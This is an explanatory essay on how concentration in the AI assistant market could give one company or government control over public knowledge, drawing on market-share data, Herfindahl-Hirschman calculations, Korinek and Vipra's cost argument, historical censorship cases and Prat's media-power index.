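# Concentration in AI models and control over public knowledge

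## How an AI model becomes a shared source of information

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary prose. Many people now ask these programs questions they once took to a search engine, a reference work or a newspaper. Google shows AI-written overviews above its search results, Microsoft's Bing can pass a query to the Copilot assistant, and users of the social network X ask its built-in model, Grok, to check facts. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the change from search engines, which give users a list of pages to read, to assistants, which read the pages and give users one finished answer.

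Fairly few companies build the most capable of these models, known as frontier models. If most people got their answers from one model, the company running it would have unusual influence over what the public believes, and so would any government that could give that company orders. Several strong rivals share the market in late 2026, so evidence is needed to judge whether it is heading that way.

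### What happens to a question

Suppose Canada gets a new health minister in March 2026, and in May a user asks a chat application who holds the post.

The application runs on a model, which consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that its developer sets by training. The developer has the model predict each next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right words more probable. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples or on ratings from human judges. Fine-tuning changes the same weights and largely settles the model's tone and which requests it refuses.

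The weights contain no table of ministers for the program to consult. They define a way of computing one quantity:

P(next word | all the text so far)

The program calculates this probability for every candidate word (strictly, fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The reply therefore depends heavily on what "all the text so far" contains, and the user supplies only part of it.

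The application begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that the user does not usually see. The AI company Anthropic publishes some of its own in *System Prompts*, including the several-page prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026. It gives the model's knowledge cutoff as the end of January 2026. The cutoff is the date when the training data ends or, in Anthropic's more cautious wording, the date past which the model cannot answer reliably. When someone asks about a current office-holder, Anthropic instructs the model to give the latest name it has, warn that the name may be out of date and point the user to web search. So the user in the example gets the old minister's name, with a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic offered alongside Opus 4.7, has a cutoff at the beginning of August 2025. If the minister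 changed between the two cutoffs, the two models could give different names at the same time, each correct as of its own cutoff.

The operator can also add text during a conversation. Anthropic names six reminders that it may send to the model. It sends some of them because a classifier (a program that sorts messages by type) has flagged what the user wrote. It attaches at least one of the six to the end of the user's message.

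If web search is on, the next step is retrieval. The software searches for pages that match the question, fetches them and adds their text to the prompt. With a government press release from March in front of it, the model is now far more likely to produce the new minister's name. Retrieval makes up for the cutoff, but the answer then depends on which pages the search returns and on how faithfully the model condenses them. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a model may misrepresent even the sources it cites. The full expression now looks like this:

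P(next word | system prompt, retrieved pages, question, reply so far)

The user wrote only the question. The operator wrote the system prompt, a search tool retrieved the pages, and the model generated the reply so far.

A model's reply may pass through an output filter before it reaches the user. Developers train either the model itself or a second, smaller model to recognise problematic output, and the application withholds whatever is flagged. A filter that lets a minister's name through may block other subjects. Sadeddine and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, as a case of a developer choosing training data to suit an opinion. They may be right, but an output filter, an instruction in the system prompt or fine-tuning could each produce much the same refusal.

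Users can inspect very little of this machinery. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for two of its other products, Claude Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic's *System prompts* index page, as it stood in late November 2026, explained that the company publishes one version for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. It does not publish the versions it uses in chats with search on. Someone who asks about the health minister with search on, which is the most sensible way to ask, therefore gets an answer under instructions that the company has not made public.

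### One copy, in the operator's hands

Most people use these models as a hosted service. They send questions to the operator's servers, where the weights stay, and receive only the replies.

A printed encyclopedia, by contrast, is hard to change once it has been sold. In early 1954, subscribers to the Large Soviet Encyclopedia received a letter from its publishers, quoted in Time magazine, advising them to remove pages 21 to 24 of one volume with "scissors or a razor blade" and insert the new pages enclosed. According to Abraham Brumberg, who edited the US government journal *Problems of Communism*, the old pages carried an admiring biography of Lavrentii Beria, Stalin's chief of secret police, who had become an "enemy" in July 1953. The new pages carried an article on the Bering Strait. The Communist Party firmly controlled the encyclopedia, and its ideologues were still pressing the compilers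 over entries in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991). Yet the state needed every subscriber's cooperation to alter a volume it had already sold, and subscribers could see from the letter exactly what was being removed.

The operator of a hosted model can change its answers without anyone else's help, by replacing a file on its own servers or editing a paragraph of the system prompt. The next person who asks can get the new answer, and the old one survives only where somebody saved it. A change may not reach everyone at once, because companies often test it on a fraction of users first and may keep older models running for a while. Anthropic's updates to its chat prompts do not apply to developers who connect their own software to its models. But the older versions also run on machines the company controls, so they are not much like an old edition in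 a library.

Readers of electronic books have already experienced this arrangement. In July 2009, copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* disappeared from the Amazon Kindles of people who had paid for them. *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (Italie, 2009), an Associated Press report, gives Amazon's explanation that a third party without the rights had put the books on sale through its self-service platform. After the rights holder complained, Amazon removed the copies from its store and from customers' devices and refunded the price. Its customer service department had implied to buyers that the publisher chose to withdraw the titles, which a spokesman called incorrect. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* reports that the deletion affected almost 2,000 customers, with refunds of 99 cents.

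One of them, a Michigan high school student named Justin Gawronski, sued because he lost his notes on the book when Amazon deleted it. TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009) reproduced the central terms of the settlement. Amazon agreed not to "remotely delete or modify" works on Kindles in the United States unless the user consents, the user asks for a refund or fails to pay, a court or regulator orders it, or it is reasonably necessary to protect the customer, the device or the network. Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, had already apologised and called the deletions "stupid".

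Amazon deleted *1984* to comply with copyright, and readers didn't need a Kindle to learn what was in the book, since libraries had printed copies. The case matters as a precedent because the seller could delete the book remotely. In a Slate article excerpted by Poynter (2009), the journalist Farhad Manjoo wrote that digital goods come with strings that "stretch back to a single decider". The word "modify" in the settlement is also significant, because a seller that can delete a book remotely may be able to revise one. Customers noticed the deletion because the book was missing and they got a refund, but they would have had neither clue if a single sentence had been changed.

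The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can keep a copy and run it. The developer cannot recall those copies, and releasing a new version does not change them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so privately held copies can be good models. However, they lack information from after their training cutoff, and running a large model takes equipment that few households own.

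### Monopolies of knowledge

The idea that whoever controls a medium also controls the knowledge in it is much older than AI. In *The Bias of Communication*, the economic historian Harold Innis (1949) traced "monopolies of knowledge" from ancient Egypt to the modern newspaper. Priests in Egypt and Babylonia held theirs through scripts that were very hard to learn, and the medieval church held one through parchment. The parchment case is the closest to AI. When Europe switched from papyrus rolls to parchment books, somebody had to recopy every text that was to survive, and Christian copyists favoured Christian writing and neglected pagan works. Innis saw this as a thorough system of censorship. A developer that selects a model's training text makes a comparable choice for everyone who later consults the model without reading the originals.

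In Innis's account, a new medium usually broke these monopolies, and it tended to take hold at the margins, beyond the reach of the people who profited from the old one. Semitic peoples in contact with Egypt borrowed only the simplest Egyptian signs and turned them into an alphabet that suited trade. Paper, a Chinese invention that reached Europe by way of Baghdad, weakened the monasteries. Printing started in Germany, where the copyists' guilds had less influence and the many small states made control easier to evade than in centralised France. When France suppressed books, printers moved to Switzerland and the Netherlands and smuggled their work back in. Changes in the law also mattered. In England, large numbers of newspapers appeared as soon as the licensing act ended in 1695.

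Edward Comor (2017), in *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge*, warns that Innis described tendencies rather than a law of history. A medium that everybody uses does not produce a monopoly of knowledge by itself, although such a monopoly would be hard to maintain without that kind of medium. Comor also takes "monopoly of knowledge" to cover control over how people interpret information as well as what information they can get, which fits a program that both finds the facts and summarizes them. Innis's history is so sweeping that his causal claims are difficult to test. Some of the monopolies he describes took centuries to escape, and none of the monopolists could rewrite every copy overnight.

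### Three conditions

The owner of an AI model can control a piece of public knowledge only if three conditions hold at once. Many people must depend on the model. The owner must be able to change it or let it go out of date. And users must fail to correct for this, either because they do not notice or because they have no other source they trust enough to overrule the model.

In 2009 Amazon had remote access to its customers' books, but few people depended on those copies, and the company backed down within days. Soviet publishers had readers who depended on them, and because the party controlled the press, they had little public correction to fear at home. But they had no direct access to the copies on readers' shelves. The owner of a hosted model always has direct access to the source its users consult. It is much less clear how many people depend on any one model, and whether rivals,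 journalists or users would catch a false answer.

A model's answers can change in several ways. An owner may change them deliberately, for instance by adding a line to the system prompt that makes a health minister's record look better than it was. That owner knows exactly what has changed and has a reason to keep quiet about it.

A government may also order the change. The company may comply even if it dislikes the order, and the law may forbid it to tell anyone. Such an order overrides a promise to customers, and the Kindle settlement, for example, includes an exception for courts and regulators. Rival companies also offer less protection in this case, because one order can bind every company in a country.

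Fine-tuning adjusts weights that affect answers on many subjects, so engineers trying to fix one fault can unknowingly disrupt answers on an unrelated subject. The owner will normally want to repair the damage, but cannot do so until someone finds it.

Finally, the owner may stop updating the model because the money has run out or a newer product has replaced it. The weights then stay the same, so without retrieval the model keeps naming whoever was health minister in January 2026, even after someone else takes the post. Retrieval can supply the new name for as long as somebody maintains the search tool, but the model still turns the retrieved pages into an answer using weights from its last round of training.

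## How concentrated the market is and what could tip it to one firm

How many people depend on any one model is hard to measure, because several companies usually help produce each answer. When someone asks a chat application who the health minister is, one company may run the application, another may have trained the model, and others may own the data centre and design its chips. These are separate markets with different leaders, and those leaders differ considerably in how they can affect the answer.

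### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia dominates the supply of chips. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a Wells Fargo estimate from February 2024 that the company had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors on which most developers train and run their models. The estimate is nearly three years old and covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the chips that Google designs for its own use. Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026).

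Chip designers and cloud companies can decide who gets to train a large model and on what terms, though they do not write the answers that users read. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. A government that wanted to influence many assistants at once might find it easier to pressure a shared supplier than each developer in turn.

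### Models

Companies that build software on someone else's model usually rent it and pay by the token, which is a word or part of one. Model developers rarely publish detailed sales figures, so researchers have turned to OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of different models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked its traffic through 2025 and found that the leading developer changed repeatedly. Anthropic's share peaked at half of all tokens early in the year, and Google's reached just above 40% by midyear. In late August, xAI, the developer of Grok, took a large share from both with a new coding model. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of the tokens, and none of them had been on the market in February.

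A statistic often cited in policy debates comes from the same marketplace, OpenRouter. In a published address to a European Parliament event, Brookings reports that closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) capture about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. It credits researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech but gives no dates or sample. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) is the source, and it uses daily OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Nagle and Yue calculated revenue by multiplying tokens by listed prices. Open-weight models averaged 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue in those months, and closed models had the rest.

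Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for renting models. Their data exclude subscription chatbots such as ChatGPT and models that people run on their own machines. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the site attracts customers who are more willing than most to use open models, so closed models may well have had an even larger share elsewhere. But the usage figure is now out of date even for OpenRouter. In June 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that open-weight models generated 69.1% of the tokens there that he could classify as open or closed. If open-weight models still cost about a sixth as much as closed ones, as they did in 2025, closed models would still account for roughly three-quarters of the revenue.

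These numbers describe use by software developers, and programming accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025. They are a poor guide to where the public gets its facts. Developer and public use differ most clearly for OpenAI. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenAI's revenue through OpenRouter was $359,000 in one week of September 2025, compared with $2.7 million for Anthropic. At the time, OpenAI's own assistant, ChatGPT, had more than half of all assistant users.

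### Assistants

Assistants are the layer with the most direct bearing on what people believe, because people read the answers there. The research firm Sensor Tower counts each assistant's unique users across its mobile app and website. By that count, ChatGPT's share fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, according to the firm's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). By the end of May, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. Every other assistant, including Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI, had less than 5%. The May figures come from 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese news report that relayed TechCrunch's coverage.

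The report also puts monthly users at more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion. That total is apparently the sum of all the assistants' users, so it would count someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini twice. ChatGPT would then reach more of the people who use assistants than its 46.4% share suggests. If the average person used one and a half assistants, there would be about 1.6 billion people in all, and ChatGPT would reach 69% of them.

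ChatGPT also lost its majority while still growing, because rivals grew faster from a smaller base. Its mobile app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, faster than any app before it.

ChatGPT's share of the market is much larger when measured by visits instead of people. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the firm Graphite's estimate that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the roughly 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, the most recent month available. The estimates of visits and people can both be right if ChatGPT's users come back much more often. Comparing Graphite's sessions with Sensor Tower's users suggests that they open it about five times as often as other assistants' users open theirs, though this comparison is rough because the two sources cover different months and use different methods.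 Frequent use probably influences people's beliefs more than having the app installed does.

Other measures leave it unclear how concentrated the market is. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, although DeepSeek had under 5% of users a few weeks later. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Similarweb showing that ChatGPT's share of web visits fell as Meta AI, Claude, Grok and Perplexity grew. The two firms also disagree about the market's size. Similarweb counted 9.5 billion visits a month to generative AI websites, while Sensor Tower counted more than 67 billion in a quarter, over twice that rate. None of these counts appears to include Google's AI overviews, which would raise Google's share, perhaps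 by a lot.

### Putting a number on concentration

Economists commonly summarise a market's concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. It is the sum of every firm's squared market share, in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40% of the market adds sixteen times as much to the score as a firm with 10%.

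For assistants, Sensor Tower's May shares give

46.4² + 27.7² + 10.3² = 2,153 + 767 + 106 = 3,026

The remaining 15.6% belongs to firms with less than 5% each. These firms add at most about 75 to the HHI, which would happen if three had almost 5% each and one had 0.6%. The HHI for assistants was therefore between 3,026 and roughly 3,100, about the same as for a market of three or four equal firms.

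The merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission issued in 2023 class a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, down from 2,500 in the 2010 guidelines. The market for AI assistants exceeds both thresholds, and ChatGPT's squared share alone exceeds the current one. The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers, though, and a company that exceeds it by attracting customers has not broken any rule. Graphite's session counts produce a far higher index. The largest chatbot's 81% share contributes 6,561, and the other five bring the total to between 6,600 and 6,900.

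A high HHI may mean one dominant firm or a small number of firms. If ChatGPT and Gemini had split their combined users evenly, the index would still have been about 2,850, but neither owner would have led. The index also treats each share as a separate group of customers, which poorly describes people who use several services at once, known to economists as multi-homing. Suppose ChatGPT names the wrong health minister. If everyone uses only one assistant, ChatGPT's users get no second answer. If most people use both ChatGPT and Gemini, more people see the mistake, but many also see it contradicted. The market shares could be identical in both cases. A better measure for this purpose is attention share, the average fraction of people's information sources that one organisation supplies.

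Counting by company can also hide the fact that two companies rely on the same model. According to Korinek and Vipra's figures, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft had 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 series powered both companies' products. Together they add 2,421 to the HHI if counted as two sellers, but 4,761 if counted as one model. Counting by model is better for assessing how a false answer could spread.

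Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, applied the index to open-weight models, using 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Concentration fell steeply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which thousands of hobbyists adapted and shared, but began to rise again in 2025. Over the year to August 2025, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen (part of Alibaba) together had 14% of the downloads of recent models. The largest uploader, with 16.4%, was a group that repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, so downloads are probably more concentrated by original developer than by uploader. Downloads are also only a rough measure of use, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million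 customers.

### Why size is an advantage

Korinek and Vipra explain how a market like this could end up with one firm. Their argument starts with costs. A developer pays a very large sum to train a model before it answers a single question, a smaller sum to fine-tune it for each kind of work, and then very little for each answer. If F is the training cost, Q the number of answers the model gives before a newer one replaces it, and c the cost of running it for one answer, then

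average cost per answer = F / Q + c

Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion on training, and each answer costs half a cent to produce. (In 2024, OpenAI charged half a cent for about 500 tokens, a price Korinek and Vipra describe as close to its running cost.) Firm A has ten times as many users as Firm B.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers over the model's life | 500 billion | 50 billion |
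| Training cost per answer | 0.2 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Running cost per answer | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents |
| Average cost per answer | 0.7 cents | 2.5 cents |

At a price of one cent, A makes $1.5 billion and B loses $750 million, although their models may be equally good. The gap widens as training gets more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year. Two years at that pace would raise the cost of training to around $9.5 billion, A's average cost to 2.4 cents and B's to 19.6 cents.

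Fierce price competition can speed up this process. Once a firm has paid for training, any price above the running cost is better than no sale. Rivals with similar models therefore undercut each other towards half a cent, and at that price they don't recover their training costs. Korinek and Vipra saw signs of this in 2024, when prices barely covered running costs. They compare it with the early years of online platforms, when many firms entered and losses were heavy until most firms gave up and the survivors could raise prices. Low prices and many competitors are therefore weak evidence that a market will stay competitive.

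General models also benefit from what economists call economies of scope. The same model can check code, plan a holiday and name a health minister, so a large developer spreads its training costs over all these uses. A company that wanted only to answer questions about public affairs would have to recover the whole cost from that one use, or rent a model from someone else.

User data also helps a leader somewhat, because conversations can be used to train the next version. Korinek and Vipra do not think this is the main source of quality, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm may gain more from extra data than a leader if the returns diminish quickly enough. Unlike a social network user, a ChatGPT user doesn't benefit much when a friend joins. Inertia helps the leader more, because people tend to keep the assistant they started with, and a flat monthly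 fee discourages them from paying for a second.

Companies can use that inertia by adding an assistant to products people already use. Google and Microsoft have built models into their search engines, email and office software, where a user may get an AI answer without having chosen an assistant. This is a form of vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. Integration can also extend to suppliers, as when Google makes its own chips or a cloud company invests in a developer. It can lower costs and prices, but it also lets a company favour its own model or deny a rival something it needs. News text could be one such input. A 2024 survey cited by Korinek and Vipra found that 79% of US news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers, which favours any developer that already owns a large store of text or can pay for access.

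Finally, a good model can help build a better one, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. A lab whose internal model writes code and runs experiments better than its rivals' models should reach the next version sooner and widen its lead further. The loop weakens if each advance is harder to find than the last. Korinek and Vipra wrote in 2024, when models were just starting to contribute significantly to programming. They now contribute far more.

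### Why no firm has won yet

Korinek and Vipra's first draft, from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. They had to revise that account within a year. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where people vote for the better of two replies. The top model had only about a 52% chance of beating the runner-up in a given comparison, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. OpenAI nevertheless kept a large lead in users, and ChatGPT held its majority for well over another year, so rivals can evidently match a leader's quality long before they match its audience.

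Followers also pay less than pioneers, partly because they can use distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger model's outputs. In the cost example, a follower with a smaller F can survive on a smaller Q. Nagle and Yue found that the best open-weight model took an average of 27 weeks to equal the best closed one on a test of graduate-level science questions in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. Several companies can also offer the same open-weight model, which pushes its price down. Nagle and Yue found 16 providers for one DeepSeek model, and Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability.

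A would-be monopolist would always face usable substitutes as long as developers keep publishing their weights, but people would not necessarily switch to them. Nagle and Yue found many customers paying more for a closed model when an open one did better on the benchmarks. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter's traffic, also found that price alone explains little about which models people use. Nagle and Yue suggest habit, trust in a brand, the cost of switching and wariness of foreign models as possible reasons, but could not separate their effects. Some customers may also have had good reasons that no benchmark measures.

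Turnover among the leading AI models is less disruptive than it looks. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a 2026 workshop, describes leading models as dominant for only a few months at a time. Yet a new model rarely draws its usage from other developers' customers. When Anthropic releases one, for example, the new usage mostly does not come from people who were using Gemini. Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025, when new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly replaced older Sonnet models. Rivals have gained share largely by attracting new users and new kinds of work, much as they did against ChatGPT. Gaining share gets harder when a market stops growing, because a newcomer must then persuade people to leave a product they already use.

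The best protection against one firm's errors would be widespread multi-homing, or using models from several firms, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) reported that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models. The larger study that replaced it, by Demirer and colleagues, found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models sent over 90% of their usage to one of them, which looks more like trying out alternatives than relying on them. These figures cover the same period as the study's firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones, so some of these firms may have been using two models from the same company.

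These are businesses, which often have engineers to compare models and a financial reason to do it. Someone who wants to know who the health minister is has less reason to check a second assistant. Sensor Tower's user counts are consistent with many people using more than one assistant, but they do not show how often a person asks two of them the same question.

### What it would take for one firm to pull away

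A firm could pull away from its rivals if it used its models to build better ones faster than others could catch up through distillation, published research and staff moving between labs. At the end of 2026 this has not happened, since several developers have models near the top and the lead still changes hands within months. Such a change might show up late in public rankings, because the model a lab uses for its own research can be better than any it sells.

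Rising costs could produce the same result without a technical breakthrough if training bills grow faster than revenue. Korinek and Vipra were unsure which would grow faster, and it remains unclear. Consumer spending in AI apps rose from $1.83 billion in the first half of 2025 to more than $4.2 billion a year later, by Sensor Tower's estimates. That 2.3-fold increase is somewhat less than the threefold annual growth in training costs that Korinek and Vipra cited. But app purchases are only part of what developers earn, and investors can cover losses for years. If investors stopped doing so, the weaker firms would probably fail or sell themselves to larger ones, and the market could narrow quite quickly.

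A firm could also come to dominate the market by controlling a bottleneck. Chips and cloud computing are concentrated enough that a supplier could seriously harm a developer, but the companies with the most power over those supplies do not own the leading assistant. Google comes closest to having everything in one place, with its own chips, cloud, frontier model, search engine and office software. It could win without the best model by making its answers the ones people see first. Its assistant had 27.7% of users in May 2026, which is well short of dominance, but it probably has more influence than that through search.

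Governments could also reduce competition by accident. Korinek and Vipra warn that safety rules may conflict with competition, because a government that considers capable models dangerous may forbid developers to publish their weights. Whatever its safety merits, a ban would remove the cheap substitutes that now limit what a dominant firm can do. Open-weight models were still plentiful in 2026 and handled most of OpenRouter's identifiable traffic that June.

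The remaining condition is that people settle on one assistant and stop consulting anything else. ChatGPT accounts for an estimated 81% of chatbot sessions, which suggests that this has gone further than its share of users implies. Such a firm does not need a lasting technical lead, because its users would rarely find out that a rival gives a different answer.

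## How a large share of users becomes influence over beliefs

An assistant can have most of the chatbot market and still change few minds if its users also watch television and read newspapers and trust those more. Economists who study the news media faced this problem before AI assistants existed, because audience figures measured how many people watched a channel but not how many of them also got news from other sources.

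### From attention to votes

In *Media Power* (2015), the economist Andrea Prat defined the power of a media organisation as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased. The measure starts with the individual voter instead of the market, and is based on attention share. If a person follows four news sources, each counts for a quarter of that person's attention. A source's attention share is its fraction of each voter's attention, averaged over all voters.

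Kennedy and Prat's *Where do people get their news?* shows how attention share differs from market share, using a hypothetical example with two television channels, two newspapers and two websites. Each outlet reaches a third of the public and has half of the market for its own medium. One third of the public follows only the first channel, another third follows the second channel and one newspaper, and the rest follow the other newspaper and both websites. The first channel then has an attention share of 1/3, the second channel 1/6 and each website 1/9.

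To get from attention to power, Prat imagines an election between candidates A and B, and an owner who wants A to win whatever the facts are. The owner's outlets report only news that favours A, while all other outlets report everything. In the simplest version of the model, each voter remembers a single news item, drawn at random from the sources that voter follows, and votes for the candidate it favours. Suppose B would have won a share s of the vote under unbiased reporting, and the owner's attention share is a. B now gets votes only from people who remember an item from an honest outlet, which is a fraction 1 − a of the public, and only a share s of those:

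B's vote = (1 − a) × s

The owner can hold B to a draw if this equals one half, so the strongest B that the owner can stop has s = 1 / (2(1 − a)). Without the bias, that candidate would have led by s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Prat uses this lead as the index of power, and substituting for s gives

Π = min(1, a / (1 − a))

The index is therefore the largest lead the owner could erase. Its maximum is 1 because nobody can lead by more than 100 percentage points.

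An attention share of 8% gives an index of 0.08 / 0.92, or 8.7 points, enough to turn a 54.3 to 45.7 defeat into a tie. At 25%, the owner could erase a lead of 33 points, turning a two-to-one defeat into a tie. At 50%, the owner's power is absolute, since the other side would need every remaining vote to tie. Power grows faster than attention share, so doubling the share from 25% to 50% triples the index.

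Prat wanted an upper bound rather than a forecast, so he chose assumptions that favour the owner. He assumed that voters are naive: they take slanted news at face value, cannot see which stories an outlet left out, and keep following it after it becomes biased. He also assumed that the owner cares only about the election and will sacrifice profit and reputation to win it, and that no rival owner slants the news the other way.

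The result also depends on how much people remember. If voters remember many items and weigh them all, the median voter decides the outcome, and an outlet that fewer than half of voters follow has no power. But if everyone follows two sources and more than half of voters follow the same one, its owner has complete power. Prat's full worst-case index lets memory differ between groups of voters in whatever way suits the owner best. This index has no simple formula, and for American news organisations it was roughly twice a / (1 − a), which Kennedy and Prat use and call the worst case.

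Universal naivety is the hardest of these assumptions to believe. Kennedy and Prat relax it by supposing that only a fraction ν of voters is naive and that the rest either correct for the slant or go elsewhere. The formula becomes

Π = νa / (1 − νa)

Prat estimated the naive fraction from the spread of Fox News, a conservative American television channel. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan had found that the Republican vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in places where cable companies introduced the channel between 1996 and 2000. Prat calculated that 8.5% of voters were naive, using the top of that range and the channel's 2012 attention share of 16.3%. A later study of Fox News implies a naive fraction several times as large, while research on newspapers found almost no effect of slant on readers' votes. Because these findings differ so much, the table shows the index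 for several naive fractions, expressed as the lead, in percentage points, that an owner could erase.

| Attention share | All voters naive | 25% naive | 8.5% naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 33.3 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 100 | 14.3 | 4.4 |

If Prat's estimate based on Fox News is about right, an owner with half of a country's attention could change the result of a close election, but not of one won by a clear margin.

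### Media power in 36 countries

Kennedy and Prat calculated the index for 36 countries, using a 2017 survey in which more than 72,000 people marked the news sources they had used in the past week. They counted outlets with the same owner as one organisation. In the average country, the most powerful organisation had an attention share of about 12% and could have erased a 15-point lead if every voter were naive. Every country had an organisation with a share of roughly 8% or more. If a quarter of voters were naive, every country would have an organisation that could erase a two-point lead, and if half were naive, 31 of the 36 would have one that could erase a four-point lead.

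The BBC had 25.1% of attention in the United Kingdom and a power index of 34%. (The paper's introduction gives 34% as the attention share, but the detailed results show that it is the index.) The internet company Naver had the highest attention share in the sample, 26.1% in Taiwan. Both were exceptions, the BBC as a public broadcaster and Naver as a mainly online organisation. Of the 88 organisations that ranked in some country's top three, 72 were television companies and only four were mainly online.

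A large audience did not always bring much power. In the United States, Facebook supplied news to 52% of respondents and News Corp, the owner of Fox News, to 46%. But Facebook's attention share was 5.8%, compared with 10.4% for News Corp, because people who got news on Facebook tended to follow more sources. People who get news from AI assistants may well follow more sources too.

Kennedy and Prat also calculated a Herfindahl-Hirschman index from the attention shares. It ranged from under 300 to about 1,500 across the 36 countries. Those levels would hardly worry a competition authority, even in countries where one organisation could have swung a close vote. The figure of just over 3,000 for AI assistants is not comparable with these because it leaves out everything users read and watch elsewhere.

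The survey was an online poll, so it gave too much weight to keen internet users. It also did not record how long people spent with each source, so someone who watches the BBC for two hours a day and glances at a website once a week counts as giving half of their attention to each.

### What the measure gives for AI assistants

Assistants are still a minor source of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% called AI their main source. The figures come from the institute's Digital News Report, which is based on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Older sources reach far more people. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) gives the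 report's figures as 54% for social media and video networks, 52% for television and 51% for news organisations' own sites and apps. Use of chatbots for news grew mainly in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and southern and eastern Europe, and Press Gazette noted that it did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of attention share. Respondents in Kennedy and Prat's data followed 7.4 sources on average. If chatbot users follow that many others as well, a chatbot is one source among 8.4, and all chatbots together have an attention share of

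10% × 1 / 8.4 = 1.2%

Even if users were completely naive, that would erase a lead of only 1.2 points. The true share may be lower, because chatbots are most popular with people who already follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 18% of the most intensive news consumers used them, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. If the 10% instead had no other source, chatbots would have 10% of attention and could erase a lead of 11 points. A single company would control only part of either total. One assistant would match the BBC's 25% share of attention only if half of the public used it as one of two sources, or if everyone used it as one of four.

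Using the index this way treats an assistant as a news source, even when it repeats what newspapers have reported. Kennedy and Prat did the same with portals such as Google News, which collect other outlets' stories, because a portal's operator can adjust the ranking to favour some stories. The case for counting an assistant as a source is stronger because its model also writes the text.

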